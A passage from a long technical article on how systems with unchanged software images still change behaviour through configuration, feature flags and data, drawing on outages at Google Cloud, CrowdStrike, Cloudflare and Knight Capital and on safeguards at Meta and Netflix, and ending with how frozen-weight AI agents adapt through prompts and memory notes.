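| Logs and login sessions | Less often | They vanish when somebody deletes the server |
| Emergency fixes | No | Operators used to make them on the server itself |

Emergency fixes changed the most when state moved off the server. An operator who could log in to a server could alter anything on it, including things no developer had thought about. But a setting stored outside the server works only if a developer has already written the program to read it.

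## How did systems with unchanged images still change their behaviour?

A program that reads settings and data from outside usually contains some code that runs only for particular stored values. Engineers can test and deploy the program without ever running that code, and the first value that activates it may arrive weeks or years later. Behavioural drift is a change in what a system does while its image stays the same. It can happen suddenly, when a new value reaches every server within seconds, or slowly, as old flags accumulate, credentials expire and matching environments diverge.

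In the best-documented cases of sudden failure, most of the companies don't say whether they replace their servers or update them in place. Their outages are still relevant because the servers ran the same software just before and just after the failure began.

### Google Cloud's outage of 12 June 2025

When another company's program sends a request to Google's cloud, a Google program called Service Control checks whether the request is authorised and within the customer's quota, or usage limit. Each region has its own Service Control, which reads the rules from a regional database. Quotas apply worldwide, so the regional databases copy each other's changes almost instantly. Ventrata, a company that depends on Google's cloud, reproduces Google's report of the outage on its status page, *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025).

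On 29 May 2025, Google began releasing a version of Service Control with additional quota checks. It released this version one region at a time, so that a fault would show up in one region before reaching the rest. No fault appeared, because the faulty code ran only after a certain kind of rule change, and nobody had made one yet. The code could not handle missing values. Google had not put the code behind a feature flag, but had built an emergency switch, which it calls a "red button", to turn it off.

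At about 10:45 Pacific time on 12 June, a new rule entered the database with some fields left blank by mistake. Within seconds every region had a copy. In each region, Service Control read the blank fields, tried to use a value that wasn't there, and crashed. It then restarted, read the same fields and crashed again.

Google's engineers began investigating within 2 minutes and found the cause within 10. The red button was ready after about 25 minutes and in effect everywhere after 40. Smaller regions recovered first. In some larger ones, so many copies of Service Control restarted at once that they overloaded the database holding the rules, and the region us-central1 took up to 2 hours and 40 minutes to recover fully. Google's public status service was also down, so customers waited about an hour for the first notice.

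| | Rules before 12 June | Rules with blank fields |
|---|---|---|
| Service Control before 29 May | Works | Probably works, because it lacks the new checks |
| Service Control after 29 May | Works | Crashes |

The gradual release tested the new program in every region, but always with the old rules. In the notation used for the checkout service, *I* changed on 29 May and *D* on 12 June, and the failure occurred only when both changes were in place. Starting a fresh copy, the usual repair for an immutable server, could not help because the fresh copy read the same rules. The mass restart also slowed the recovery.

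In *Quick takes on the GCP public incident write-up*, Hochstein (2025), a software engineer who writes about outages, compared the unused code to a land mine that nobody had stepped on during the rollout. Google wrote in its report that a feature flag would have exposed the fault in staging, the trial environment. Hochstein asked how Google could know this, given that the code had been in production for two weeks without failing. His doubt is reasonable, because a flag turns code on in one place at a time, and if no rule there activates the faulty part, the trial still looks successful. The flag would have helped if testers had written such a rule, or if Google had still been turning the checks on gradually when the blank fields arrived.

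ThousandEyes, a company that monitors internet services, measured the outage from outside Google and published the results in *Google Cloud Outage Analysis* (2025). Identical requests to the fitness service Fitbit timed out in some places, returned errors in others and succeeded in a few. Requests to the music service Spotify consistently returned a code meaning "not authorised". ThousandEyes inferred that some copies of Service Control had treated the blank fields as a refusal of permission instead of crashing. Google's report mentions only crashes, so this explanation is less certain than the measurements.

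Ventrata reported that its own systems were still working, but that some of its customers' checkout orders and payments might not be going through. For Ventrata, the change was in *R*, the replies from another company's service.

### A flag, two files and a switch

About three weeks earlier, Google had a separate outage in which the state that changed was a feature flag. Google Cloud's *Google Compute Engine (GCE) issue impacting multiple dependent GCP services across zones* (2025) reports that a configuration change on 19 May mistakenly turned off a flag that controlled how one component sent information about the condition of virtual machines to others. Google sells some machines at a discount because it can take them back, and the ones it was taking back got stuck while shutting down. The backlog slowed the creation of other machines in two regions. Safety checks meant to make such changes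 spread gradually failed to start. The disruption lasted 8 hours and 42 minutes.

In July 2024, a data file crashed Windows computers running CrowdStrike's security software, the Falcon sensor. The sensor frequently receives files describing new kinds of attack, so that it can detect them without a new software release. CrowdStrike's *Channel File 291 Incident Root Cause Analysis* (2024) classifies these files as "configuration data". In a sensor version from February 2024, the definitions specified 21 inputs for one type of file, but the program supplied only 20. Tests didn't reveal the mismatch because the test files allowed any value for the 21st input, so the sensor never tried to read it. The same was true of the first files sent to customers.

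On 19 July, a new version of Channel File 291 required a specific value in the 21st position. The sensor read past the end of its list when it tried to get that value, and crashed the computer. An automatic checker had approved the file because it also assumed 21 inputs. The sensor had been through Microsoft's certification tests, but those tests use the channel files current at the time, so they could not cover one that CrowdStrike wrote five months later.

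Cloudflare, which carries and filters traffic for other companies' websites, had two outages in late 2025. The first began with a file that no person had edited. Cloudflare's servers use a machine-learning model to score how likely each request is to come from a bot, and a "feature file" lists the traits the model considers. A database query generated a new file every five minutes, and the company distributed it to its whole network (Cloudflare, 2025). On 18 November, engineers changed the database's access permissions, and the query began returning duplicate rows. The file normally listed about 60 traits, but it grew beyond the 200 that the servers' program could accept.

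A newer version of the program failed and returned error pages. The older version kept running but gave every request a bot score of zero, so customers who blocked bots also blocked many legitimate visitors. The second failure is harder to notice because an ordinary check would find the servers running.

Engineers were updating the database gradually, and a bad file appeared only when the query ran on an updated part. The network therefore failed, recovered and failed again, which made the team suspect an attack. The errors began at 11:28 UTC, and most traffic was flowing again by 14:30, after Cloudflare stopped generating files and sent out an old one. Updating the database gradually did little to limit the failure, because each file made from it still went to the whole network at once.

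On 5 December the state that changed was in Cloudflare's global configuration system. Engineers were gradually releasing a change that let servers inspect larger requests, to protect customers against a newly disclosed vulnerability. An internal testing tool could not handle the larger size and wasn't needed at the time, so they turned it off through the global system, which reaches every server within seconds. According to Cloudflare (2025), this exposed a bug that had gone unnoticed for many years. The company had often used the same switch to disable misbehaving rules, but never on a rule of this type. The outage lasted 25 minutes and affected customers accounting for about 28 per cent of Cloudflare's web traffic.

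In each case, the value kept outside the image spread faster than anyone could react. *Fail at Scale*, Maurer's 2015 article about Facebook's failures, lists rapidly deployed configuration changes first among three "easy ways to cause an incident".

### Knight Capital's missed server and reused flag

Knight Capital, an American stockbroking firm, lost more than $460 million on 1 August 2012 because of an error that immutable servers might have prevented. The US Securities and Exchange Commission describes the error in its order *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), which Knight accepted without admitting or denying most of the findings.

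Knight's order router split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to stock exchanges. It still contained code for a function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. Power Peg originally counted the shares it bought or sold so that it would stop once an order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved this counter to another part of the program and did not retest Power Peg.

In July 2012, Knight wrote code for a new trading programme at the New York Stock Exchange. The code was meant to replace Power Peg and reused the flag that had once activated Power Peg. A technician copied it to seven of the router's eight servers but missed the last one, and no second person checked. When orders marked with the flag arrived on 1 August, seven servers handled them correctly. The eighth ran Power Peg, which had no working counter to stop it and kept sending orders. In about 45 minutes,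 212 customer orders led to 4 million trades in 154 stocks.

If Knight had started all eight servers from one new image, the eighth could not have kept the old code by accident. The flag would have activated the same code on every server, and the orders would probably have gone through normally.

Knight's attempted repair increased its losses. While the bad orders were going out, staff removed the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly. Incoming orders still had the flag, and Power Peg was still on those servers, so they began running it too. An operator with immutable servers could make the same mistake by rolling back to the previous image. The flag would then activate the old code on all eight servers. Rolling back the image is safe only if the old program can handle the current flags and data.

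### Flags, credentials and environments that age

Power Peg was dangerous because nobody had deleted it. Once developers have extended a flag from two users to everybody, as in Uber's release, the flag has no further purpose, but the stored switch and the old branch of the code remain until someone removes them. That work is easy to postpone because it brings customers nothing new. Meanwhile, developers change the surrounding program without running the unused branches, as Knight did in 2005.

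A forgotten flag can also undo a launch. Suppose the online shop introduced a new way of calculating discounts two years ago by setting a flag to "true", but left the default in the image as "false". One night, new checkout servers start while the flag store is unavailable. They use the default and calculate discounts the old way, while servers that started earlier still have "true" in memory. Servers running the same image now give customers different prices, even though nobody changed anything that day.

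Credentials expire, so they can cause a failure even if no stored value changes. Suppose the checkout service identifies itself to the payment provider with a certificate issued on 1 March and valid for 90 days. On 1 May an automatic job puts a new certificate in the secrets store. A container that started on 20 April and reads its certificate only at start-up still has the old one. It works until 30 May, when the provider starts refusing its connections. A container that started on 2 May is fine. Frequent replacement helps, since a team that replaces every container weekly would never notice the problem.

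Environments can drift apart too. Many teams describe their servers, networks and databases in text files, and a tool builds the environment from them. The test environment and production usually have separate files, or at least separate values. During an outage, an engineer might double the number of connections that the production database allows and forget to do the same in the test environment. Months later, an image that needs the extra connections would fail in testing but work in production. If the engineer had raised the limit only in the test environment, the image would pass its tests and then fail for customers in production. One can still apply Traugott and Brown's test for divergence to these files by asking how a change to production also gets into the definition of the test environment.

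A team can't make its test and production environments identical. A reader of Hochstein's blog, Surfing Complexity, commented on the post *Why do config changes keep coming up in major incidents?* that the configuration is what makes the two environments different, so nobody can fully test a production configuration anywhere else.

### Two containers, one image, different settings

Suppose the shop runs its checkout service on Kubernetes. One settings record holds the number of seconds to wait for the payment provider and the number of attempts to make before giving up. The developers pass the wait time as an environment variable, which stays fixed until the container restarts. They pass the attempt limit as a file, which Kubernetes keeps up to date and the program rereads every minute.

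Container A starts at 09:00, when the settings allow 2 attempts of 10 seconds each. The operators want customers to wait less, so at 10:00 they change the settings to 5 attempts of 3 seconds each, which should reduce the longest wait from 20 seconds to 15. At 11:00 traffic increases, and Kubernetes starts container B from the same image.

| Container and time | Seconds per attempt (environment variable) | Attempts (file) | Longest wait |
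|---|---|---|---|
| A at 09:00 | 10 | 2 | 20 seconds |
| A at 10:05 | 10 | 5 | 50 seconds |
| B at 11:00 | 3 | 5 | 15 seconds |

Container A is using one old value and one new one. Its customers may wait 50 seconds, which is longer than under either the old settings or the new ones, and nobody chose or tested that combination. An engineer who compares the two containers finds the same image digest, and the settings record correctly shows 3 and 5. If the engineer replaces container A to see whether that helps, the problem goes away, but the evidence is lost too.

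The same delay can hide a mistake. If the operators had typed "3s" where the program needs a plain number, container A would have kept running with its old value, but container B would have failed to start. If traffic had stayed low, the error might have gone unnoticed for weeks, until a machine broke down one night and Kubernetes had to start its containers somewhere else. The team would then look for the cause among that night's events. Restarting the containers whenever their settings change avoids both problems but gives up some of the speed that made outside settings attractive.

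### How many incidents start with configuration?

To judge how common the pattern is, we need counts of incidents, not just a handful of famous outages, and those counts vary a lot.

At Facebook, configuration changes caused 16 per cent of service-level incidents, including major outages, according to *Testing Configuration Changes in Context to Prevent Production Failures* (Sun, Cheng and colleagues, 2020). The paper cites the 2015 conference paper on Facebook's configuration tools that The Morning Paper summarised. Continuous Delivery 2.0's summary of the same research, *Facebook Configuration Management (Six)*, gives the sample as three months of high-impact incidents. That is a short period at one company, and the figure is more than ten years old. Sun and colleagues also report that faulty configurations were the second largest cause of disruptions in one of Google's main production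 services.

*Cloud Uptime Archive* (2025) reports a much higher share, with configuration errors causing most of the outages at Microsoft's Azure and Google Cloud at every level of impact. It sorts the causes given in the companies' own failure reports into seven classes, including code errors, overload, network problems and maintenance. The study left out Amazon's cloud, which gave a cause for only 2.1 per cent of its events.

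The two results aren't directly comparable, because Facebook's figure comes from internal records of serious incidents, while the cloud figures depend on what companies chose to publish and how they described it. Configuration is probably a major cause of failures at large companies, but its exact share seems to depend heavily on which incidents are counted.

A more recent paper, *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (2025), measures how engineers resolved incidents instead of what caused them. They resolved 13.0 per cent by correcting or adjusting the configuration, 6.3 per cent by undoing a configuration change, and 8.9 per cent by returning to earlier code or an earlier version of a library. Configuration did not necessarily cause all of the 19.3 per cent resolved by changing it, because some adjustments only raised a limit, such as a timeout, to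 get through a capacity shortage.

Calling a changed setting the "cause" of an incident can also be misleading. Sun and colleagues analysed hundreds of these incidents and found that typing errors were rarely to blame, because companies review and check their changes. Often the new setting was valid and the fault was in the program. In one case, an administrator of Hadoop, a system for processing large amounts of data, turned on a standard security setting. This made Hadoop run code with an unknown bug, which appeared only when someone later used a particular maintenance function. In another case, the database HBase accepted a setting of 2, although only values from 0 to 1 made sense. It didn't crash, but it became slower.

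Google's outage in June 2025 could count as a code error, because the program couldn't handle a blank field, or as a data error, because the field should not have been blank. An analyst who classifies incidents by the last change will attribute many to configuration or data that an analyst looking for the underlying bug would attribute to code. The last change is more useful for studying behavioural drift, since the bug had been in the image for two weeks without affecting anyone.

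### Are configuration changes riskier, or just more frequent?

Configuration might appear in so many incidents because people change it so often. Hochstein raised this possibility in the Surfing Complexity post, and also suggested that people may remember outages involving configuration and forget the others. He didn't believe either explanation, but the first deserves a proper answer.

Suppose a company makes 9,000 configuration changes and 1,000 code releases in a year. The configuration changes cause 30 incidents and the releases cause 10. Configuration changes therefore cause three quarters of these incidents, but each change is only a third as likely as a release to cause one, with a rate of one in 300 compared with one in 100.

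Facebook may have been in a similar position. Its engineers made thousands of configuration changes a day, more than they made to code, according to Sun and colleagues. Configuration changes caused 16 per cent of high-impact incidents. If code changes caused at least as many, the average configuration change was safer than the average code change. But the other 84 per cent includes incidents that neither kind of change caused, so the figures don't establish which kind was riskier on average.

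Maurer found other evidence suggesting that a system with fewer changes has fewer failures. Facebook's incidents fell substantially at weekends, although people used the site about as much as on other days. In one six-month period, the only two weeks without an incident were Christmas week and the week when employees were busy writing reviews of their colleagues. Most of these incidents were too minor for users to notice, and the data covers every kind of change without separating configuration from code.

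The best evidence that frequent changes don't fully explain configuration's role in incidents comes from Wikimedia, the organisation behind Wikipedia. *Characterizing Post-Incident Software Evolution* (2026) found that the changes engineers made in response to incidents were 4.6 times more likely to target server configuration than their other changes. If configuration featured in incidents only because people changed it so often, its share of the repairs would probably be close to its share of ordinary work. The comparison isn't conclusive, because it covers a single organisation and engineers may change a setting to prevent a failure that started in the code.

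Hochstein suggested several reasons why configuration changes might really be more dangerous. He was most convinced that companies put more effort into making code changes safe. He had seen this at Netflix, where the deployment tool Spinnaker could release code one region at a time well before it could do the same for configuration. He also thought it mattered that engineers seldom write tests for configuration values and that some problems appear only in production. He was unsure whether configuration is naturally harder to release in stages. Cloudflare's second outage fits his main explanation well, because the gradual release system handled one change safely while the other change went everywhere at once.

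He was least sure about a more flattering explanation, that older and more reliable systems let operators control more through configuration, so their remaining failures tend to involve it. A reader added that faulty code released behind a flag starts failing when someone turns the flag on, which looks like a configuration incident even though the fault is in the code. Both effects would raise configuration's share of incidents without making any single configuration change more dangerous.

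These studies don't provide the risk per change, which an engineer needs to know when choosing between a new setting and a new release. But the frequency objection supports the view that a fixed image doesn't keep a system's behaviour fixed. If configuration causes many incidents only because people change it thousands of times a day, then people are altering the system thousands of times a day while its image stays the same.

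## Did moving the state make it easier to control?

Settings became easier to control when they moved to central stores, mainly because a change there leaves a record. Suppose the online shop's checkout service starts timing out. If its operators edit files by hand on 50 servers, somebody has to compare 50 disks and ask colleagues what they remember changing. If the timeout is stored in a configuration service that keeps a history, an engineer can look up who changed it, when, and what the old value was. The team can also review the next change before it takes effect, try it on one server, and restore the old value if something goes wrong.

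At Facebook, a tool called OpsStream collected recent changes to settings and software. Thousands of engineers were making changes, so the list was too long to read during an outage. Maurer explains that when a program failed, its error report therefore also listed any recently changed settings that the failing request had read. One of those settings was often the cause. Such a report could not have included hand edits that nobody recorded.

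However, a central store can spread a mistake to more customers. A typing error on one of 50 hand-edited servers affects about 2 per cent of the shop's customers. The same error in a central store can affect all of them within seconds, as Google's and Cloudflare's customers found in 2025. Central storage is therefore safer only if the company tests a new value before every server receives it.

Rolling back is harder for data than for settings. Suppose image 41 of the checkout service records prices in euros and image 42 records them in cents. Image 42 saves an order for €49.99 in the database as 4999. It then turns out to have a fault, so the operators go back to image 41. The rollback doesn't change the saved order, and image 41 reads its price as €4,999. Restoring last night's copy of the database would undo the change to cents but lose today's orders. The usual precaution is to release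 a version that can read both formats first, and start writing the new format only later.

### Configerator's four safeguards

Facebook's Configerator is a good test of the case for central stores, because thousands of engineers could use it to change the live site. Tang and colleagues described it in a 2015 paper, which The Morning Paper quotes at length. Engineers write short programs that generate the settings files, and save both in git, a version control system that keeps every earlier version. A new value goes through up to four checks before it reaches all the servers.

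First, validators test a new value against rules that developers have written, such as a permitted range. Another engineer then reviews the change, as they would a change to code. If the change affects the website or apps that users see, automated integration tests run the affected parts together in a sandbox, a copy of the system that serves no customers. The last check is a canary, a trial of the change on a small part of the live system. A file called a canary spec might prescribe a trial on 20 servers and then on a cluster of several thousand, and require that users on servers with the new value click on links nearly as often as other users. If the results are bad, Configerator automatically restores the old value.

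The canary test takes about ten minutes. Saving the approved change in git takes another 5 seconds, a program that watches git takes about 5 seconds to fetch it, and distribution to hundreds of thousands of servers on several continents takes about 4.5 seconds. Testing accounts for almost 98 per cent of the wait, but without it a mistake would reach every server in under 15 seconds.

Validators catch only the mistakes that someone thought to write a rule for. Xu and Legunsen (2019), in *Configuration Testing*, cite Facebook's finding that 22 per cent of its configuration incidents came from valid changes that triggered bugs in the software. They propose running a program's own tests with the exact value about to go live. For example, one setting in Hadoop's file storage system names a file containing the key for logging in to another machine. A validator can check that the file exists and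 looks like a key, while a test can also try to log in with it.

Xu and Legunsen tried this on 45 faulty settings from earlier research, and the tests caught all of them. In 43 cases they only had to put the new value into a test that came with the software. They called these results preliminary. Since all 45 settings were faulty, the trial couldn't show how often the method would block a good one. It could do so because many existing tests work only with the value their author originally chose.

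A ten-minute canary trial misses faults that become visible only after hours of traffic, such as a slow memory leak.

### Gatekeeper

Gatekeeper, Facebook's feature-flag system, runs on top of Configerator and controls which users get a new feature. When someone opens Facebook, Gatekeeper checks conditions such as the person's country, type of phone or number of friends. Of the people who meet the conditions, a set percentage, chosen at random, get the feature. A new feature typically goes first to its own developers, then to 1, 10 and 100 per cent of employees, then to perhaps 5 per cent of users in one region, and finally to users worldwide.

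In 2015 Gatekeeper made billions of checks per second, which used a significant share of the processing power of Facebook's front-end servers. Facebook considered this worthwhile, and in 2014 its engineers created or updated tens of thousands of Gatekeeper projects.

A feature limited to 1 per cent of users can still affect others, because if the new code crashes a server, it affects everyone using that server. According to Maurer, Facebook therefore first gave such a change to 1 per cent of the users on a few servers. If it chose 20 servers out of 100,000, for example, about one user in 500,000 would get the change.

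### AutoCanary and the cost of false alarms

Configerator's canaries originally depended on engineers knowing which services their change could break. Meta, formerly Facebook, built AutoCanary to choose which canaries to run. At first the owners of each service had to list the settings it used, but the lists soon went out of date, partly because a service can use a shared library that reads settings of its own. AutoCanary now tracks which servers read which settings. When someone changes a setting, it finds the services that read it, runs the canaries of those that have enrolled, and blocks the change if any canary fails.

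Requiring every canary to pass causes trouble when canaries sometimes fail for no good reason. If canary *i* passes a safe change with probability *p*ᵢ, and the canaries fail independently, the chance that a safe change passes all *n* of them is

*P* = *p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ

Meta gives a hypothetical example in which a safe change passes three canaries 86 per cent of the time. Adding three more lowers this to 23 per cent, so the new canaries must pass together only about 27 per cent of the time (0.23 ÷ 0.86). One of them causes most of the drop. Skipping it raises the chance of passing to 76 per cent, so on its own it passes only about 30 per cent of safe changes (0.23 ÷ 0.76).

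Removing the worst canaries helps, but the rest can still block many safe changes. If a change must pass 100 canaries and each passes 99 per cent of safe changes, a safe change has a 37 per cent chance (0.99^100) of passing them all. The real figure might be higher, because the formula assumes that canaries fail independently, and one network fault can make many fail at once.

To find unreliable canaries, Meta built Canary Spec Doctor, which repeatedly runs each canary on a change to a setting that no program reads. Such a change can't break anything, so any failure must be a false alarm. AutoCanary skips canaries that fail this test too often, until they improve. The average failure rate of individual canary runs fell by more than two-thirds. Meta knows of only one large incident since then that a skipped canary might have caught.

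When Meta wrote this account, AutoCanary protected over 80 per cent of the services whose failure could cause a large incident. After an earlier drive doubled that coverage, configuration changes triggered a smaller share of large incidents. This is encouraging, but Meta was introducing other safeguards at the same time, so we can't attribute the whole drop to AutoCanary.

Meta also points out that it could prevent every incident of this kind by stopping all configuration changes. But engineers would then have no quick way to repair other incidents, and they couldn't do their daily work. Meta's *Configurations* (2026), a podcast with two of its engineers, describes a faulty setting that had reached four regions and was causing errors for Instagram users. Because Meta was releasing the setting one region at a time, engineers could tell which change was responsible and quickly reversed it.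 If the fault had been in the server software, they would have had to redeploy the software in all four regions.

### Checks that need checking

False alarms also lead people to ignore real ones. On the podcast, engineer Joe Romano described somebody who tried to release a setting that crashed every server it reached. When the canary failed, the person assumed the failure was noise and tried again. Meta now has a program that combines the results of repeated attempts. It detected the recurring crashes and warned the person to stop, which Romano said prevented a major outage.

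*Making Deployments Safe at Meta* (KL, Korenkov and colleagues, 2026) describes the system that now judges whether servers are healthy after any change to code or configuration. Over one year, Meta cut its false alarm rate from 12.1 to 2.7 per cent. Two senior engineers classified 500 failures by hand and got almost the same rate. Letting service owners replay a proposed check against 30 days of past measurements helped, because they could see which real faults it would have caught and how many false alarms it would have raised.

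The checks go out of date too. A service changes daily while its check stays the same, and KL and colleagues found that many checks eventually stop measuring what they were meant to measure. Most owners never changed a new service's default checks, so improving those defaults did more good overall than helping individual owners write better checks. Meta has in effect added another large collection of settings that somebody has to maintain.

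Settings that a program reads only when it starts are now among the riskiest at Meta and the hardest to test. A server can pass its canary without using the new value, then fail at its next restart. Meta forces some services to restart during the canary, and it releases changes more slowly to services that need longer to pick them up. A normal canary and release takes about half an hour, while the slower ones take a couple of hours on average.

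The slower releases combine hundreds of changes. If a batch fails, staff find the bad change by repeatedly dividing the batch and testing the parts, which used to take 8 to 10 hours. Meta now uses AI to identify the most likely causes first. But developers who use AI also produce more changes, and if the number of changes triples while the risk per change stays the same, the number of incidents triples too. One idea under discussion at Meta is to put all new code behind settings, which are quicker to undo. That would leave even more of the system's behaviour outside the image.

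### Settings that nobody can edit in place

In GitOps, a practice common among Kubernetes users, files in a git repository describe the settings and software that should be running. Like the old repair tools, a program repeatedly compares the live system with these files and re-applies them wherever the two differ, so a manual change made during an outage won't last unless the engineer also edits the files. The files therefore reliably describe whatever they cover, but they don't cover customers' records or anything else that nobody has listed. If a file contains a mistake, the program applies that too.

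Kubernetes lets a team mark a settings record as immutable, so nobody can edit its values. To change a value, the team creates a record with a new name and edits the deployment to refer to it, and Kubernetes replaces the containers. This would have prevented the 50-second wait in the example with two containers, but the team can no longer make changes that take effect in seconds. The deployment stays editable because otherwise nobody could switch to the new record. Somebody with permission can also delete an immutable record and create one with the same name and different values.

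NixOS, a version of the Linux operating system, applies the same principle to the whole machine. *Purely Functional System Configuration Management*, an early paper about it, explains that NixOS builds software packages, configuration files and control scripts from specified inputs and never modifies them afterwards. A new configuration doesn't overwrite the old one, so the owner can go back to it. But programs still write other files while they run.

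*Erase your darlings* (Christensen, 2020) describes a way to deal with those files. NixOS needs only two directories to start, one for booting and one for the fixed software and settings. Christensen, who works on NixOS, resets the main part of the disk to a blank copy at every start, and NixOS then recreates the standard directories. Anything worth keeping has to be on a separate part of the disk. Christensen keeps the machine's private keys, certificates, saved network connections, paired Bluetooth devices and users' home directories, among other things.

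Christensen has to name only the files to keep, while users of a repair tool have to name the stray files to delete. A forgotten file disappears at the next restart, when its owner may still remember creating it, instead of puzzling someone during an upgrade three years later. Christensen restarts machines fairly often for this reason, and has used the method on database servers as well as laptops. The database would have to be on the list of files to keep, and the method doesn't check whether its contents are right.

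### Testing data as if it were code

Netflix's catalogue, which lists its titles, the countries where each one is available and whether viewers can play it, has to change constantly. In January 2016, Netflix became available in 130 countries when a few pieces of data changed at midnight, according to InfoQ's transcript of a talk by Lavanya Kanchanapalli. The slides for the talk, *Crisis to Calm*, treat a data change as equivalent to a code release. They list automatic checks for duplicate or missing items, trials with the newest data, staged releases, and a way to return every service to an older version.

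Even so, Netflix later had an outage in which nobody had deployed code or changed a setting. Amados (2026) reports in *The Data Canary* that someone repairing an earlier incident had accidentally emptied a data feed for some titles, and viewers had trouble playing them. Each source of data had its own checks, but these missed the fault in the combined catalogue. Amados writes that Netflix had no equivalent of its code canaries for this data. That is surprising after Kanchanapalli's talk. Amados doesn't mention the earlier trials, which may have covered other uses of the catalogue.

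Netflix now gives each new version of the catalogue to one group of servers while a second group keeps the current version. It sends some real viewers to each group and compares how often they start playing something. If the new version does worse, Netflix stops the trial and doesn't publish it. The whole process has to fit into about ten minutes because another version soon follows. Netflix's ordinary canary tests take 30 to 60 minutes, so it accepted less statistical certainty for this faster one.

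To test the system, engineers damaged the catalogue on purpose, for instance by blocking popular titles, and exposed about 0.2 per cent of worldwide traffic to the trial. They detected the damage within 2.5 to 4 minutes. Smaller faults are probably harder to detect. For example, wrong subtitles on a film few people watch would hardly change how often viewers press "play".

### What Cloudflare changed after its outages

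In December 2025, after its two outages, Cloudflare promised to release configuration changes as carefully as software. It already released software in steps, starting with its own employees and then free customers, and automatically reversed a release if the measurements got worse. It had not done this for configuration changes, but in a plan called "Code Orange: Fail Small" it promised to do so for all production systems by the end of March 2026. It also promised to make its services handle bad input better and to give staff faster access to their tools in an emergency.

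Part of this work caused another outage on 20 February. Cloudflare announces some customers' own blocks of internet addresses so that traffic for them reaches its network. Staff used to remove blocks by hand when a customer asked, and Cloudflare wrote a program to do it more safely. Tuber and Trumic (2026), in *Cloudflare outage on February 20, 2026*, explain that the program requested the blocks awaiting deletion but left a value in the request empty, so the service returned every block and the program began deleting them. Cloudflare's test data wasn't realistic enough to reveal the mistake.

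An engineer stopped the program after 50 minutes. By then it had taken about 1,100 of 4,306 blocks off the internet. Many customers could restore theirs through Cloudflare's website, but for about 300 blocks the program had also deleted the records that connected them to Cloudflare's services. Engineers had to restore these records and send them to every machine. They finished more than four hours after the program stopped. Cloudflare was already building a system that would save copies of such data and let engineers restore one quickly, but it wasn't ready.

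Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2026) announced on 1 May that the programme was complete. A new tool, Snapstone, packages a configuration change, releases it gradually and reverses it if the servers' health worsens. Teams can use it for data files like the one behind the November outage and for switches like the one behind the December outage. Snapstone handles settings much as immutable infrastructure handles software, by replacing a fixed package with a newer one.

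When Cloudflare's servers receive a file they can't read, they now keep using the last good one where possible. Maurer had recommended this in 2015. Cloudflare created backup routes to 18 important services and practised using them with more than 200 staff. It also wrote mandatory engineering rules, and AI reviewers check all its code against them.

Cloudflare says this work would have prevented both of the 2025 outages. That is plausible, since a gradual release would probably have exposed either fault while it affected only a small share of traffic. But some changes can still spread quickly. The May announcement says that Cloudflare's own configuration changes no longer reach the whole network instantly "in most cases". It doesn't say this about customers' changes to their settings, which in December were still reaching the network within seconds.

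## How can a model with frozen weights keep adapting?

A model with frozen weights can behave differently tomorrow if it reads different text. *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?* (Mirtaheri, Armandpour and colleagues, 2026) represents a model's behaviour as π_θ(· | *c*), the probability of each possible output given the weights θ and the context *c*. Freezing the model holds θ constant, as immutable infrastructure holds *I* constant in the formula for the checkout service, but anyone who can change *c* can still change what the system does.

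Most of the evidence comes from agents. An agent is a model running in a loop, where it can call tools such as a search engine, read the results and choose its next step. The program that runs the loop, which researchers call a harness, puts together the context for every step, so outside state affects the model mainly through the harness.

### Matching the stores

Suppose the online shop adds a customer-service agent that runs on a frozen model. The shop's staff write a system prompt, the instructions that the harness puts at the start of every conversation. The agent looks up the shop's policies in a retrieval index, which finds passages similar in meaning to a query. It keeps notes for later sessions in memory files. A router sends easy questions to a small model and hard ones to a large model. Product switches turn abilities such as web browsing on or off, and credentials and tool permissions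 determine whether the agent can issue refunds.

| In the checkout service | In the agent | Where the match is loose |
|---|---|---|
| Database | Memory files and retrieval index | A database query returns exactly the rows it asks for, but a similarity search may return irrelevant passages |
| Configuration | System prompt | A setting does only what a developer programmed, but a prompt can ask for anything and the model may not comply |
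| Feature flags | Model routing and product switches | A flag selects code within one image, but a router may select a model with different weights |
| Secrets store | Credentials and tool permissions | A program has fixed uses for a key, but an agent can put a new tool to uses nobody planned |

The system prompt differs most from its counterpart because, unlike a setting, it lets people request behavior that no developer prepared for. If the shop's staff tell the agent not to promise delivery before Friday, it will probably comply at once. Editing a prompt is therefore more like logging in to a server and changing whatever needs changing, though the result is less certain.

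Data is also harder to separate from configuration in an agent's memory. *ReasoningBank* (Ouyang, Yan and colleagues, 2025) describes a memory system that inserts an agent's old notes into its system instructions, alongside the rules its operators wrote. Almost any sentence in an agent's memory can work as a setting, whereas only a few rows in the shop's database did, such as the tax rate.

Commercial products already keep this kind of state. ChatGPT has been able to save facts about a user between conversations since 2024, and Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, reads a project's instruction file when a session starts. *Learning on the Job* (Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem, 2026) describes Spark, a memory service for businesses in which a rule one agent writes becomes available to every agent connected to the same memory, whichever model it runs on. Spark also deletes stale rules and derives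 new ones from groups of old ones, so its contents can change overnight even if no agent writes anything.

### One agent, two sessions

On Monday, a customer asks the shop's agent to take back a lamp she bought with a gift voucher. The agent creates a return label and then tries to issue a replacement voucher. The shop's system rejects the request because creating the label closed the order. The customer gets no voucher, and the harness records the session as a failure.

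The harness then gives the agent the conversation and the correct order of steps, and prompts it to write one lesson. The agent writes, "WHEN a customer returns something bought with a voucher, THEN issue the new voucher before creating the return label." The harness saves this sentence in a memory file and ends the session.

On Tuesday, another customer wants to return a kettle bought with a voucher. The agent searches its memory for voucher returns, finds the note, issues the voucher first and succeeds.

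| | Monday | Tuesday |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | θ | θ, identical in every bit |
| System prompt and tools | Same | Same |
| Relevant note in context | None | One sentence |
| First action | Create the label | Issue the voucher |
| Result | Failure | Success |

One success doesn't prove that the note helped. Models usually choose among likely outputs at random, so the agent might have got the order right on Tuesday anyway. Finding out requires repeating the task many times with and without the note.

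Tablan and colleagues did this with a benchmark in which an agent serves simulated bank customers and has to find the bank's rules in about 700 documents. They ran each of 97 tasks four times. One version of the agent kept no notes. Another was told after each attempt only whether it had succeeded, and wrote its own lesson. A third also received the correct sequence of actions after a failure. With Mistral Large, the agent that wrote lessons without corrections succeeded 1.6 times as often as the one without notes, and the agent that received corrections succeeded 2.6 times as often. The agent with corrections also solved 22 of the 84 tasks that the agent without notes never solved. With a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 5, corrections raised the success rate from 24.8 to 39.7 per cent.

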